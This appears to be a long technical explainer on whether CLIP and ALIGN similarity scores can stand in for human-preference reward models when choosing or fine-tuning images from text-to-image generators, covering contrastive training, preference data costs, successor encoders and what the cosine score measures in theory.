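# CLIP and ALIGN as substitutes for human feedback in image generation

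## Why image generators need a reward, and what a substitute for human feedback must do

An image generator produces a picture from a text prompt. After the initial training, developers often improve the generator with a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an image and returns a score. They use the score to select images or to train the generator further. Most reward models are fitted to the choices people make when comparing generated images. CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) and ALIGN (Google, 2021), which score how well a picture matches a caption, can provide a reward without any human ratings of generated images. Researchers have used the CLIP score both to choose among finished images and to train generators. Almost all the published evidence concerns CLIP rather than ALIGN. How far such a score can replace human feedback depends on what that feedback contributes and what it costs.

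### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, closely related designs that start from an image of pure random noise and remove the noise in steps. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, describe the flow version. At each step a neural network receives the noisy image, the current noise level and an encoding of the prompt. It outputs a direction, which points towards the average of the clean images consistent with those inputs. The sampler moves the image a short distance that way and calls the network again, 40 times in their experiments. Layout emerges early and fine detail late. One prompt with different starting noise gives different pictures, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so a reward always has something to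 choose among. (The prompt encoding can itself come from CLIP's text encoder. That use of CLIP is separate from scoring finished images.)

To train a diffusion model, developers take captioned images, add a known amount of noise to each, and penalise the network for the squared error in its prediction of that noise. This loss measures only how well the network imitates the training images. McAllister and colleagues point out that it has a single minimum, which the training set determines. Developers curate that set only lightly, because at this stage they want the model to learn as much about the world as possible. A generator that reached the minimum would therefore reproduce the web's mixture of good and bad pictures and its careless captioning.

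Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *ImageReward* (2023), add that this noisy training material differs from the prompts that users type. They attribute several faults to the mismatch: wrong numbers of objects or wrong relations between them, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful or biased content. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues asked people to label about 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available generator, as good or bad matches to simple prompts. The labellers accepted 70.4% of the images when the prompt specified a colour, but only 34.4% when it specified a count.

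Better generators still need a second stage of training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, against a combination of rewards. The model's rating rose by 69 points on Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between images without knowing which model made them. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

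Developers want this second stage to produce more beautiful images or more expressive lighting, but nobody can write such goals as a loss function. They settle for what McAllister and colleagues call proxy rewards, measurable quantities that developers hope cover most of what people want.

### How choices become a reward

Lee and colleagues could use good-or-bad labels because their prompts were simple and the criterion was clear. They expected rankings to be more informative for artistic or open-ended prompts, and the field has mostly adopted rankings. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of two images made for the same prompt and a human choice between them. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt. Without ties, a ranking of four images gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36.

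The standard bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each image has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of the choice:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scored image when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. Developers fit a reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) works through the effect of one training step. The step changes almost nothing when the chosen image already scores far above the rejected one, but when the order is wrong, it raises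 the chosen image's score relative to the rejected one's.

This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every image's score for a given prompt leaves all predictions unchanged, so the choices provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts. The model also gives each image one score for everyone, so when two groups of people have opposite tastes, it can only average them. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) lists diverse and conflicting preferences among the field's open problems.

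A finished reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator untouched but multiplies the cost of every picture. The alternative is to train the generator itself, with an objective that pays for reward and charges for change:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(new generator, original generator)

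KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new generator's distribution of images has drifted from the original's, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Lai and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the ideal new generator's probability of producing an image for a given prompt is the original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities for that prompt sum to one.

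The effect of a difference in reward depends heavily on β. If the original generator produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the trained generator with β = 1 produces the higher-scored image about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. Errors in the reward are exponentiated too, so an image whose reward is too high by 1 is boosted by the same factor as an image that deserves the extra point.

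Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the human-chosen image higher. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, so a model can rank every pair correctly and still produce rewards that are badly scaled for training.

100% is not a realistic ceiling either, because people disagree. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, cite agreement as low as 73% between annotators of preference data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines 5,016 comparisons, each with at least ten decisive votes, from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of preference pairs. In 14.2% of them, the votes split 60 to 40 or closer. At 60 to 40, a conventional statistical test needs about 260 votes to detect the preference nine times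 out of ten. A reward model that misjudges such a close pair has made a different kind of mistake from one that prefers an image with an obvious defect, such as a three-legged horse.

### What the feedback costs

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues recruited annotators through a professional annotation company, trained them with written criteria, and had inspectors check each annotation. After two months they had 136,892 preference pairs for 8,878 prompts. Pick-a-Pic, also from 2023, collected preferences more cheaply from users of a web interface, who typed their own prompts and picked the image they liked better. It has over 500,000 examples, according to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026). A later collection, HPDv3, holds 1.17 million comparisons, according to *PosterReward* (2026). Ban and colleagues used around 5 million votes for their Arena reward model, about 36 times the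 number of pairs in the ImageReward set. The votes were cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.

Datasets of the same size can differ in quality. *DyCoRM* (2026) describes a dataset that keeps a label only if more than 70% of the annotators agree on it, which leaves 23,378 image pairs. This rule requires several people to look at each pair and discards some of their work.

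The extra votes do seem to improve the generator. Ban and colleagues trained generators against versions of their reward model trained on different amounts of data, then measured how often a vision-language judge (a large model that processes image and prompt together) preferred the result to the original generator's image. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 preference pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. These figures come from single training runs, and the difference between 100,000 and 500,000 pairs is too small to mean much. Most of the gain came with the first 100,000 pairs, roughly the size of ImageReward's dataset.

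Asking people directly during training is possible but slow. In an experiment by McAllister and colleagues, one author compared 3,200 pairs of newly generated images over about four hours, and the generator visibly improved. Their automated runs used 432 pairs per round for up to 1,000 rounds. At the author's pace of 4.5 seconds per pair, a 1,000-round run would take one person 540 hours.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, avoid the reward model by training the generator directly on preference pairs, but people still have to supply the pairs. The pairs also go out of date, a problem Liu and colleagues describe as a distributional shift. A fixed dataset covers the images that generators made when people voted, while a generator in training moves on to images that nobody has judged. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend collecting pairs from models close to the one in training,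 which means collecting new pairs repeatedly as the generator changes. This makes an existing score that needs no votes attractive, even if it is somewhat worse than a reward trained on human preferences.

### Prompt match and visual quality

When people choose between two generated images, they consider at least whether each image matches the prompt and whether it looks good. Annotation schemes often separate these judgments. Xu and colleagues, for example, collected ratings for alignment with the text and for fidelity (image quality) before asking for an overall ranking. A preference pair records only the overall choice. Its two images usually differ in style, flaws and correctness at once, so one cannot tell from the label which difference decided the choice.

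Su and colleagues split the reward r(x, c) for image x and prompt c into two parts. The first is the image's average reward over many prompts, which depends only on the image and mostly reflects its looks. The second is what remains after subtracting that average, and it depends on how well the image fits the prompt. The two images in an ordinary preference pair differ in both parts, and a reward model can predict many choices correctly from looks alone. If the test instead pairs one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt, the first part cancels when the two rewards are compared, leaving only prompt match.

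Training can improve how well images match the prompt while worsening image quality, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues asked nine raters per comparison to judge the two qualities separately, and found that training on good-or-bad labels had improved prompt match but slightly worsened image quality. Ban and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained for human preference alone. Their model's win rate against the original generator for faithfulness to the prompt fell below 50% and kept falling, while its images looked as good or better under the Arena reward.

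McAllister and colleagues compared two rewards. PickScore, a version of CLIP trained further on human choices, raised an independent measure of human preference but did poorly on an independent measure of prompt match. A vision-language model that judged whether the image matched the caption did roughly the opposite, and a weighted sum of the two rewards did best on both measures.

This distinction matters for CLIP and ALIGN because both were trained to learn which text belongs with which image. That training gives a direct reason to expect their scores to track how well an image matches its prompt. Any ability to track how good the image looks would be a by-product, so the two abilities need separate evidence.

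### Three demands on a substitute

A score that replaces human feedback must at least rank images for the same prompt the way people would. Pairwise accuracy tests this, but preference datasets often pair images from different generators, whereas best-of-n selection and training compare images from a single one. Images from one generator tend to be more alike, so accuracy on a mixed dataset may overstate how well a score ranks them.

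A substitute must also respond to the particular errors that people notice, such as a wrong count or a fused hand. Average accuracy is a weak check on this. Suppose that one preference pair in twenty depends on a counting error. A score that can't detect counting errors still gets half of those pairs right by guessing, so it loses only 2.5 points of overall accuracy, but it doesn't reward a generator for counting correctly. Rewards trained on human feedback have similar gaps. Su and colleagues found that several, including PickScore, were near chance at telling correct from incorrect descriptions of spatial relations.

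Finally, the score must keep ranking images well and catching errors while a generator is being trained to raise it. Accuracy on a fixed dataset and tests of single errors cannot establish this, because both use images that were not optimised to raise the score. During training, any quality that the reward leaves out can drift. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a reward for accurate lettering, which can fail to account for the rest of the picture or even damage it. Reward hacking is the general term for cases where the reward rises while the quality it was meant to track stays flat or falls.

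Rewards built from human choices are vulnerable to over-optimization too. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev against PickScore alone, or against their own reward model, which was built from millions of votes, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. A fair comparison of CLIP with human-trained reward models therefore measures how soon each one fails and what the images look like when it does.

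## How CLIP and ALIGN are built and trained

CLIP and ALIGN are both dual encoders, meaning that each has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare them directly to produce the score. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) presented OpenAI's CLIP, and *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang et al., 2021) presented Google's ALIGN. Both groups wanted to train image recognition on text from the web rather than on hand-labelled categories.

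### From picture and prompt to a single number

CLIP comes in several sizes. For ViT-L/14, one of the largest, the software first shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels long and cuts out the central square. The image encoder, a Vision Transformer, divides this square into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Each of its 24 layers then updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches, an operation called attention. After the last layer, one vector of 1,024 numbers represents the whole picture.

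A separate network processes the prompt. A tokenizer converts the text to lower case and splits it into at most 76 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A 12-layer transformer then processes the tokens, and each token can use information only from those before it. The marker at the end of the text can therefore use information from the whole prompt, and CLIP represents the text with the 768-number vector at that position.

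The two vectors differ in length, and their entries have no common meaning yet. CLIP multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, a step called linear projection, to get two embeddings of 768 numbers. (ALIGN projects only the text vector, to the length of the image vector.) Both models then divide each embedding by its geometric length, so that it has length 1, and take the dot product: they multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products. The result is the cosine similarity, which for any two vectors u and v is

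cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The CLIP score is the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a prompt.

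Some information is lost before the image and text are compared. If a generated picture is 1,024 pixels square, each patch covers 64 by 64 original pixels, so a small hand may occupy only one or two patches. Words beyond the token limit don't affect the score.

The scoring function in OpenAI's CLIP code repository returns the cosine times 100. The scaling doesn't change how images rank, but it does affect training when the score is used as the reward. Suppose one image's cosine is 0.05 higher than another's. At the optimum of the reward objective with a KL penalty and β = 1, using the cosine as the reward multiplies the first image's probability relative to the second by e^0.05, or about 1.05. Using the cosine times 100 multiplies it by e^5, or about 148.

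### The contrastive loss

At the start of training the networks are random and their cosines mean nothing. Training then proceeds in batches of image-caption pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the software computes all N² cosines and poses a multiple-choice problem in both directions: find each image's own caption among the N captions, and each caption's own image among the N images. If x_i and y_i are the image and text embeddings of pair i, the contrastive loss for that pair has two parts:

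image to text: −log [ e^(cos(x_i, y_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(cos(x_i, y_j)/τ) ]

text to image: −log [ e^(cos(x_i, y_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(cos(x_j, y_i)/τ) ]

The fraction in each line is a softmax, which turns N cosines into N positive shares that sum to 1. The loss is small when the true match's share is close to 1. The temperature τ divides every cosine before the softmax, and training adjusts it along with the networks. CLIP's loss averages the two directions over the batch, while ALIGN's adds them, which only doubles the result.

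For example, a batch might contain three image-text pairs. The first photo shows a dog on a beach, the second a surfer with a dog, and the third a bowl of soup.

| Cosine | "my dog at the seaside" | "surfing lesson with Rex" | "tomato soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Surfer photo | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Soup photo | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 multiplies each cosine by 100. In the first row, the true caption's share is e^30 / (e^30 + e^20 + e^15), or 99.995%, so the loss is close to zero. In the first column, the dog photo's share is only 73%, for a loss of 0.31, because the surfer photo also fits "my dog at the seaside", with a cosine of 0.29. That cosine also lowers the share of the surfer photo's true caption in the second row to 88%, for a loss of 0.13. The average loss over all six terms is 0.073, nearly all of it due to that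 one mismatched pair.

The loss treats every caption from another pair as wrong, so the next training step pushes the surfer photo away from a caption that describes it correctly. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption "usually noisy and imperfect".

The temperature is necessary because cosines range only from −1 to 1. Without it, even a perfect result in a batch of 32,768 pairs (a cosine of 1 for the true caption and −1 for all others) would give the true caption a share of only 0.02%. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07, a multiplier of about 14, which gives the true caption in the first row above a share of 74%. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. ALIGN's temperature starts at 1 and, in a smaller version that Jia and colleagues used for comparisons, settled at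 about 1/64. When they fixed it at 1/32 instead, the model found the right caption for only 39.6% of photos in COCO, a standard set of captioned photos, down from 51.7%.

With a multiplier of 100, small differences in cosine produce large differences in probability. In an example from OpenAI's repository, CLIP compares a picture of a diagram with the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". It gives the first label 99.3% and the second 0.4%, which implies that their cosines differ by only 0.055.

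Once the true caption's cosine is about 0.1 higher than the others, widening the gap barely lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to every cosine in the batch doesn't change it. In theory, this makes the cosine an estimate of how much more often an image and a text occur together than chance would predict.

ALIGN also applies label smoothing of 0.1 to its loss. In its usual form, this sets the target for the true match at about 90% rather than 100% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the whole batch. The loss is then lowest at a specific gap between the cosine similarities of matched and mismatched pairs, whereas without smoothing a wider gap always lowers it. With ALIGN's batch of 16,384 and temperature of 1/64, that gap is about 0.19.

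Each image in a CLIP batch is compared with its own caption and with 32,767 captions that belong to other images. Most of those describe something else entirely, so a rough idea of the subject is enough to rule them out. A batch will seldom include a caption that differs from the true one only in the number of dogs. Adding more wrong captions still helps. When Jia and colleagues kept only a quarter of them, the success rate on COCO fell from 51.7% to 48.7%.

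Radford and colleagues first trained a transformer to predict each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words the caption contained but not their order. Replacing word prediction with the matching task made learning another four times faster. The gain came from no longer requiring the model to account for every word. This is a drawback when the model is used as a reward, because a user who types "three red cups" expects the image to match every word.

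### Two datasets and two designs

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million pairs by searching public web sources for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They then added common two-word phrases, titles of popular articles and entries from WordNet, a lexical database. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

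Jia and colleagues built ALIGN's dataset without such a list. They took images with their alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture, and applied simple filters. These removed pornographic and very small images, texts attached to more than ten images, texts with very rare words, and texts shorter than three words or longer than twenty. This left 1.8 billion pairs, with captions such as "file london barge race 2 jpg".

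A larger dataset can make up for this noise. Jia and colleagues trained the same model separately on three million pairs from the carefully cleaned Conceptual Captions dataset and on three million alt-text pairs. It found the right caption for 18.9% of COCO photos after training on Conceptual Captions, but for only 8.1% after training on alt text. With 12 million alt-text pairs, it found the right caption for 23.8%.

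The table compares the two designs and their results. The last four rows give recall at 1, the percentage of queries for which the model ranks a correct answer first. Both models are zero-shot here, meaning they were not trained further on the test collections. Flickr30K is another collection of captioned photos.

| | CLIP | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 400 million, from 500,000 queries | 1.8 billion, lightly filtered alt text |
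| Image encoder | ResNet or Vision Transformer | EfficientNet-L2 |
| Text encoder | transformer similar to GPT-2 | BERT-Large |
| Longest text | 76 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Logit multiplier (1/τ) | starts at about 14, capped at 100 | starts at 1, about 64 in a smaller version |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Flickr30K, image to text | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Flickr30K, text to image | 68.7 | 75.7 |
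| COCO, image to text | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| COCO, text to image | 37.8 | 45.6 |

ResNet and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the image. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three Vision Transformers. The results in the table come from the best of these, a ViT-L/14 with an extra round of training at 336 pixels.

ALIGN matched CLIP at finding a caption for a photo and was seven to eight points better at finding a photo for a caption. Scoring images as a reward is closer to the second task, since it compares images against a fixed text. But in a retrieval test, the model picks one photo out of 1,000 or 5,000, nearly all of different scenes. Best-of-n selection compares images generated from the same prompt, so retrieval results are weak evidence of how well a score ranks them.

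The wording of the text also affects the score. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's recall by one to two points in these tests by putting "a photo of" in front of every caption.

The datasets used to train CLIP and ALIGN predate today's text-to-image diffusion models, so they contain almost no examples of the flaws typical of those models' images.

### What separate encoders gain and lose

The two encoders work independently, so each input needs encoding only once. Comparing 1,000 images with 1,000 captions takes 2,000 encoder passes, plus a million dot products that take almost no compute. A network that processes image and text jointly would need a million passes. Jia and colleagues describe such models as "orders of magnitudes slower" and impractical for search.

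In best-of-n selection the prompt stays the same, so scoring each additional candidate takes only one pass through the image encoder. The ViT-L/14 image encoder has 304 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as FLUX.2-dev. Generating the candidates therefore takes far more compute than scoring them.

The score is also differentiable, which means that calculus can give the effect of a small change in any pixel. If u is the image embedding before scaling, and û and v̂ are the image and text embeddings at length 1, then

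gradient of the cosine with respect to u = (v̂ − cos(u, v) û) / |u|

This vector gives the direction in which the image embedding must turn to approach the text embedding. Standard software carries the calculation back through the image encoder to the pixels, and can continue into the generator that made them. The text embedding stays constant throughout. A human vote shows which image is better but provides no such direction. Networks that process image and text jointly can also supply gradients, so the dual encoder's advantage over them here is mainly that it needs less computation.

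Because the encoders are separate, the image embedding is computed without the prompt. The same 768 numbers must hold the information needed for any prompt, and image and text interact only through one dot product at the end. In a network with cross-attention, each word can draw on particular patches of the image, so the network can check whether the patches that show a cup are also red.

BLIP, a 2022 model from Salesforce, can score an image-text pair either by the cosine similarity of separate embeddings or by processing the image and text together. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how BLIP combines contrastive training with captioning and image-text matching. For the matching task, BLIP's text network uses cross-attention to the image, and a small final layer, the matching head, outputs the probability that the two belong together. The cosine is faster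 to compute, so a system can use it to choose a shortlist and then rank the shortlist with the matching head.

Although ALIGN processes images and text separately, it outperformed every earlier cross-attention model on Flickr30K and COCO after training on those collections. Jia and colleagues credit the scale of its data. Those tests rarely depend on fine distinctions, though, and CLIP's image embeddings can be coarse. Radford and colleagues tried to use them to find duplicate pictures in their data. Pictures of different soccer balls, or of different flowers of one species, came out as almost perfectly similar because people would describe them in the same words. Yet two copies of one picture with fur or stripes sometimes had surprisingly low similarity if they had been resized by different methods. The researchers trained a separate duplicate detector instead.

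Both failures involve comparisons between images, but they may also affect the CLIP score because it uses the same embeddings. An image generator asked for a soccer ball produces many pictures that fit those words equally well, and a person choosing among them would look at the differences that the embedding tends to lose. The sensitivity to resizing is a separate concern because changes that don't matter to a viewer can alter the embedding.

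### Which weights became public

OpenAI released CLIP's weights, the trained numbers needed to run the model, under a permissive licence but kept the training data private. It released the small ViT-B/32 in January 2021 and ViT-L/14 a year later. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP describes the model as a research output and puts any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. The card also advises using CLIP only in English, and notes that the model struggles to count objects and that its data over-represents people in developed countries and younger, male internet users. Despite these cautions, the copy of ViT-L/14 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had about 6.4 million downloads in a single month of 2026.

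Google published neither ALIGN's code nor its data. The downloadable ALIGN weights come from Kakao Brain, a Korean company that rebuilt the model in 2022 and trained it on COYO-700M, its own public collection of 700 million image-text pairs. Kakao Brain's *COYO-ALIGN* uses smaller encoders than Google's best model. On COCO, it scored higher than a Google ALIGN of the same size, with 61.2 against 55.4 from image to text and 43.1 against 41.7 from text to image. Google's largest version still scored higher from text to image, with 45.6. People who test "ALIGN" today are therefore usually testing Kakao Brain's model rather than the one in Google's paper.

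This difference in access largely explains why the research on rewards is about CLIP. Anyone could compute a CLIP score from January 2021 onwards. By the time outsiders could compute scores with an ALIGN model, CLIP was already built into the field's tools and data.

According to *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* by LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets, LAION used scores from the released ViT-B/32 to filter its largest collection, LAION-5B, which contains 5.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. Kakao Brain's *ALIGN (base model)* reports that the two billion English pairs had to have a cosine above 0.28. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on this data and also use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. When a developer scores their pictures with CLIP, a weakness in CLIP could therefore affect both the pictures and the scores.

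### The successors

Later dual encoders have changed the data, the loss and the size of the networks, but most still score by the cosine between two embeddings. The open-source project OpenCLIP reproduced CLIP on public data. Its code page, *open clip*, lists an ImageNet accuracy of 75.5% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 79.2% for a network of the same design trained on the same number of samples from the public DataComp-1B collection. Better data alone can therefore add almost four points. OpenCLIP uses the same scoring formula as CLIP but produces different scores, so a threshold such as 0.28 does not carry over from one model to another. Readers need to know which model produced a "CLIP score" to interpret it.

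Retrieval accuracy varies even among OpenAI's own CLIP models. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports that the smaller ViT-B/16 finds the right COCO photo for 31.5% of captions. That is about six points below the best CLIP.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, changed the loss itself. Zhai and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice problem with a yes-or-no question about each pair:

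match score = t × cos(x, y) + b

loss for one pair = −log sigmoid(z × match score), where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch

Training adjusts the multiplier t and the offset b, which start at 10 and −10. A pair with a cosine of 0 therefore starts with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000. This is a sensible starting point because, in a batch of 32,768 images and their captions, only one in every 32,768 possible pairings is a true match.

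In CLIP's loss, the share that goes to a caption depends on the other captions in the batch. SigLIP's match score depends only on the one image and text, and its sigmoid can be read as the probability of a match. That probability assumes the training mixture, in which mismatches outnumber true pairs by thousands to one, so it is not the chance that a user would accept the picture. The new formula doesn't change how images rank against one prompt, because t is positive and the offset b is the same for every image. The offset matters only when a developer uses the probability itself, for example to set a minimum standard. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users who classify images with SigLIP typically apply a softmax over the candidate labels anyway, which cancels b.

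Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss worked clearly better when training with small batches. The gap closed as batches grew, and the gains from larger batches had largely levelled off for both losses by about 32,000 pairs. In the comparison from *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, a large SigLIP model finds the right COCO photo for 52.2% of captions, far more than any of OpenAI's models. It also differs from them in data and network size, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss alone.

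*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps this loss and adds others. One trains the model to produce captions. Two more are self-supervised, meaning that they need no text. In masked prediction, for instance, the network learns to fill in information about hidden parts of the image. The added losses make the model better at locating things in a picture. Some versions accept images in their original proportions, and the training data covers many languages. These changes affect what the image embedding contains but leave the formula for the match score the same.

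Most of this work kept the limit on text length. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) notes that OpenCLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and similar models generally neglect longer texts. This directly affects their use as rewards, because people now write prompts of a paragraph or more. The newest open model in the family, Mistral's Clipstral from November 2026, has no fixed limit. *Clipstral* (2026) compares it with about a dozen recent encoders, including two from Meta: MetaCLIP 2, which learns from captions in languages from around the world, and Perception Encoder, which also handles video. The table gives text-to-image recall at 1 for the larger model of each earlier family. DOCCI has photos with long, detailed captions, and XM3600 has captions in 36 languages.

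| | COCO | DOCCI | XM3600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 56.1 | 75.9 | 49.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 50.8 | 81.8 | 53.9 |
| Perception Encoder | 57.3 | 84.9 | 12.9 |
| Clipstral | 55.5 | 93.8 | 56.6 |

On COCO's short English captions, all four models score well above the 37.8 that CLIP reached in 2021, although the test procedures differ somewhat. The models differ much more on long captions and other languages. Perception Encoder would be poorly suited to scoring images against most non-English prompts, while MetaCLIP 2 accepts many languages but takes at most 77 tokens of text.

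Clipstral returns to CLIP's symmetric softmax loss, with a learned multiplier. Mistral trained it on a pool of 7.6 billion image-text pairs in batches of about 150,000. The score is still a plain cosine, but the model can process a long prompt in full and an image at its original size and proportions. This should make it better suited to current image generators than the 2021 models, though retrieval results do not test whether its rankings of generated images agree more closely with people's.

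Higher resolution has not solved the problem of small details. The Clipstral paper tested this with 191 large photos, averaging 2,246 by 1,583 pixels. Each photo had one correct caption and one to three false ones that differed only in a single detail, such as the colour of distant statues. People picked the right caption 98.6% of the time, but every encoder tested scored within 10 points of chance when given the full image. The images kept their original resolution, so shrinking cannot be the main cause. Models that use one large network for both images and text did no better. Like dual encoders, they reduce the picture to a single embedding before comparing it with the caption.

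## What the cosine score measures in theory

At the known optimum of the contrastive loss, the CLIP score compares how often an image and a caption occur together with how often they would by chance. Real encoders do not reach this optimum, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is the training or the cosine itself.

### The score at the optimum

Take one image x and a shuffled list of N captions. One caption comes from p(c | x), the distribution of captions that accompany this image in the training data. The others come from p(c), the distribution of all captions regardless of image. If caption i is the real one, the probability of the whole list is p(c_i | x) multiplied by p(c_j) for every other caption j. Dividing by the product of all N values of p(c_j), which doesn't depend on which caption is real, leaves one ratio:

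R_i = p(c_i | x) / p(c_i)

By Bayes' theorem, caption i is the real one with probability R_i / Σ_j R_j. The loss is lowest when the softmax shares equal these probabilities. The shares are proportional to e^(cos/τ), so cos/τ must then equal log R plus a term that is the same for every caption on the list. *OODBench* (2026) gives this derivation for the image-to-text direction, where the extra term can differ between images.

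The text-to-image half of the loss leads to the same ratio, because p(c | x) / p(c) equals p(x | c) / p(x). Here the extra term may vary only with the caption. Both conditions hold together only if the term is a single constant, a result that *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) uses for the symmetric loss:

cos(x, c) / τ = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ] + constant

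The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption. It is 0 when the two occur together as often as chance predicts. If a caption has a probability of one in a million overall but one in a thousand for a particular image, the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. With CLIP's final temperature of 1/100, the cosine is then 0.069 above the chance level.

The constant is unknown, so this kind of loss recovers the ratio only up to a multiplicative factor, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out. SigLIP's yes-or-no loss does fix the constant. According to the derivation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the constant is the logarithm of the prior odds of a match, which is −10.4 for a batch of 32,768. ALIGN's label smoothing changes the optimum by compressing the scores of poor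 matches towards a floor, but it leaves the order of captions within a batch unchanged.

The derivation assumes that training reaches the best possible solution and that the encoders can represent any table of ratios, but neither is true in practice. A dot product of two 768-number vectors can't reproduce arbitrary ratios between millions of images and captions. Pictures with melted fingers hardly ever occur in the training data, so for a generated one, both p(x) and p(x | c) are close to zero, and the score depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate.

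### What an ideal score rewards

When the prompt is fixed, p(c) is the same for every candidate image, so the ideal score ranks images by p(c | x), the probability that an image x found on the web has the prompt c as its caption.

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle". A catalogue photo of a red bicycle might have exactly that caption one time in 1,000. A good photo of the same bicycle on a wet Paris street might have it one time in 20,000, because most people would mention Paris or the rain. The catalogue photo is 20 times as likely to have the caption, so its cosine score is 0.03 higher, even though many users would choose the Paris photo.

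The ranking does not account for how probable the image itself is. If the bicycle's spokes are smeared, the image becomes far less probable, but p(x | c) and p(x) can fall by the same factor, leaving the ideal score unchanged. A defect lowers that score only if it changes the caption people would write for the image. The same applies to beauty, unless the prompt asks for it. With "a beautiful red bicycle", the score is higher for the kind of image that people tend to call beautiful on web pages.

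*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar preference for the literal when CLIP judges captions rather than images. In 2,400 comparisons between a plain description and a comment written to be engaging, people found the comment more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIP scored the plain description higher 80% of the time.

Su and colleagues split a reward into its average over prompts and a remainder. For an ordinary preference reward, the average mostly reflects how attractive the image is. If the same split is applied to the ideal contrastive score, the average over random captions equals −KL(p(c), p(c | x)) plus the constant, so it depends on how far the image narrows down its possible captions. An image with very specific content has a low average because almost any random caption is wrong for it. Neither the average nor the remainder of the ideal score measures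 attractiveness as such.

### Using the ideal score to train a generator

Under a KL penalty, the best new generator multiplies the original's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them. With cos/τ as the reward and β = 1, the probability of producing image x becomes proportional to

original(x) × p(x | c) / p(x)

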